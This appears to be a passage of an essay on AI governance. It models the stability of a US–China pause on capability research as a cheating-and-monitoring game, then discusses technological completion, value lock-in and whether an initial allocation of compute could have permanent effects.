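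In its scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its progress from copying. If the leader stops, copying helps less and less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips, the gap between their models doesn't change. But compute doubles every six months, so a follower that started to cheat after two years would have 16 times as many chips as when the pause began and could do its own research four times as fast. It would catch up in 5.7 months.

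The leader has to discover cheating within the catch-up time to respond before it loses its lead. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff then equals the 2.5 from keeping to the pause. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that 32% chance, and monitoring costs each country more.

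| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | What each country gains over racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile in month 19, although neither country has broken it and the gap between their models is as wide as on the first day. The agreement could last until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never agree to a pause if it cost twice as much. If the follower committed to doing as much safety research as the leader, cooperation would be more valuable and the pause would last until about month 25.

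A more equal division of compute makes cheating harder to prevent. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Preventing cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for it at the original price. They could still agree if monitoring cost half as much. Governments that equalise compute as a condition for a pause would therefore need cheaper inspections than governments that leave one side ahead.

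The payoffs are invented, so the month in which the agreement fails isn't a prediction. The game also assumes that a country suffers a serious loss as soon as its rival passes it. In the scenario, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. So the shrinking catch-up time matters less if only the final milestone counts.

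That catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so a cap that froze each country's total would keep it at 12 months. Under Plan A, the United States and China pause for five years at the level of top human experts, which is much longer than most of the agreements in the model could last with growing compute. A freeze could make the agreement last longer, but it would also remove the growth that otherwise limits the delay from a small share of compute. A country with a small share would then have more reason to reject the terms, so negotiators would have to bargain harder over the division.

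### Would every path end in the same place?

Over centuries, an allocation might affect only when people invent things. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, as long as research does not effectively stop. Funding can bring some capabilities forward. Neglected ones would arrive later, by another route or when better tools make them achievable with very little effort.

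The conjecture depends on research continuing. Dividing compute differently is unlikely to end research by itself. In the growth equation, any developer with compute eventually reaches any finite level, even if β is below 1 and the developer's share is small. A permanent ban, a catastrophe or a world government that feared new inventions could end research. An allocation could make these outcomes more or less likely, for instance by making a dangerous race easier to avoid.

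Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could fail even if research continued. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried and however compute was divided among them. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, and the chance of that depends on the number of independent developers. If only one project could build a dangerous system, and it had a 90% chance of permanently refusing, the system would probably never exist. If four projects could build it, each with the same independent chance of refusing, the chance that all four refused would be about 66%.

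Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only which capabilities people will have. As Bostrom says, the results may still depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and culture around them, and chance. Two worlds could have the same technology while one is a democracy and the other a dictatorship.

William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that such differences could last as long as civilisation does. An event matters in this way only if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and we can predict whether those effects make that future better or worse.

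The initial allocation of compute could determine which of two developers led if they were nearly level when feedback became strong, because a few hundred thousand chips might then be enough to put one ahead. The allocation would make little difference if copying kept them close, or if the same developer would end up with the chips through trade under either rule.

Most political arrangements haven't lasted. MacAskill argues that this is because past rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and faced inventions and enemies they hadn't expected. Advanced AI could remove these limits. A government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies in many places. It could then periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. In *AGI and lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl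 Shulman argue that institutions of this kind could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

A government wouldn't need to have all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The argument requires the risk of losing power to keep falling. Suppose it is 10% in every term. After ten terms, 10,230 years have passed and the leaders have a 35% chance of still being in power, but sooner or later they will lose it. If the risk instead halves with each term, they have an 81% chance of keeping power for ever. (The risks are invented.)

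If Bostrom's conjecture is true, this fall in risk is more plausible, because once people have invented everything important, no new weapon or industry can upset the existing order. The two arguments are therefore compatible, since every path could lead to the same technology and the people who held power when it arrived could stay in power.

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is a reason not to say that the effects of an initial compute allocation could last for ever, but a billion years would still be an extraordinarily long time for them to last.

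MacAskill's closest parallel to a compute allocation is the settlement of space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their first owners could hold them indefinitely. Some would sell or give theirs away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. Chips, by contrast, lose most of their value within a few years. The advantage from an allocation of chips could last indefinitely only if its holders turned it into something more durable, such as control of an army or ownership of land in space.

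Predicting whether the effects are good is the hardest condition for a regulator to meet. MacAskill thinks a global dictator would probably be worse than the average person, because people who seek that much power are more likely to be cruel. If so, a regulator can reasonably prefer allocations that make a dictatorship less likely. It is much harder to know whether the world would be better in a thousand years if one ordinary company led instead of another. So even if the initial allocation determined the whole future, a regulator might have no reason to favour either company.

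MacAskill isn't confident that any of these events will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. An allocation of compute could account for only part of that, because it would have to decide who led, the leader would have to gain lasting power, and that power would have to survive. If each step had a one in four chance, given the ones before it (again, an invented figure), the chance of a permanent effect would be about 1.6%. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations could not reasonably ignore such a chance, though someone who cares mainly about the next few decades could.

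Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. A compute treaty could likewise expire after five years unless its members renewed it, which would give countries with small shares a chance to renegotiate. This precaution has little downside, but it works only if the largest holders can't use those five years to become strong enough to ignore the expiry date.
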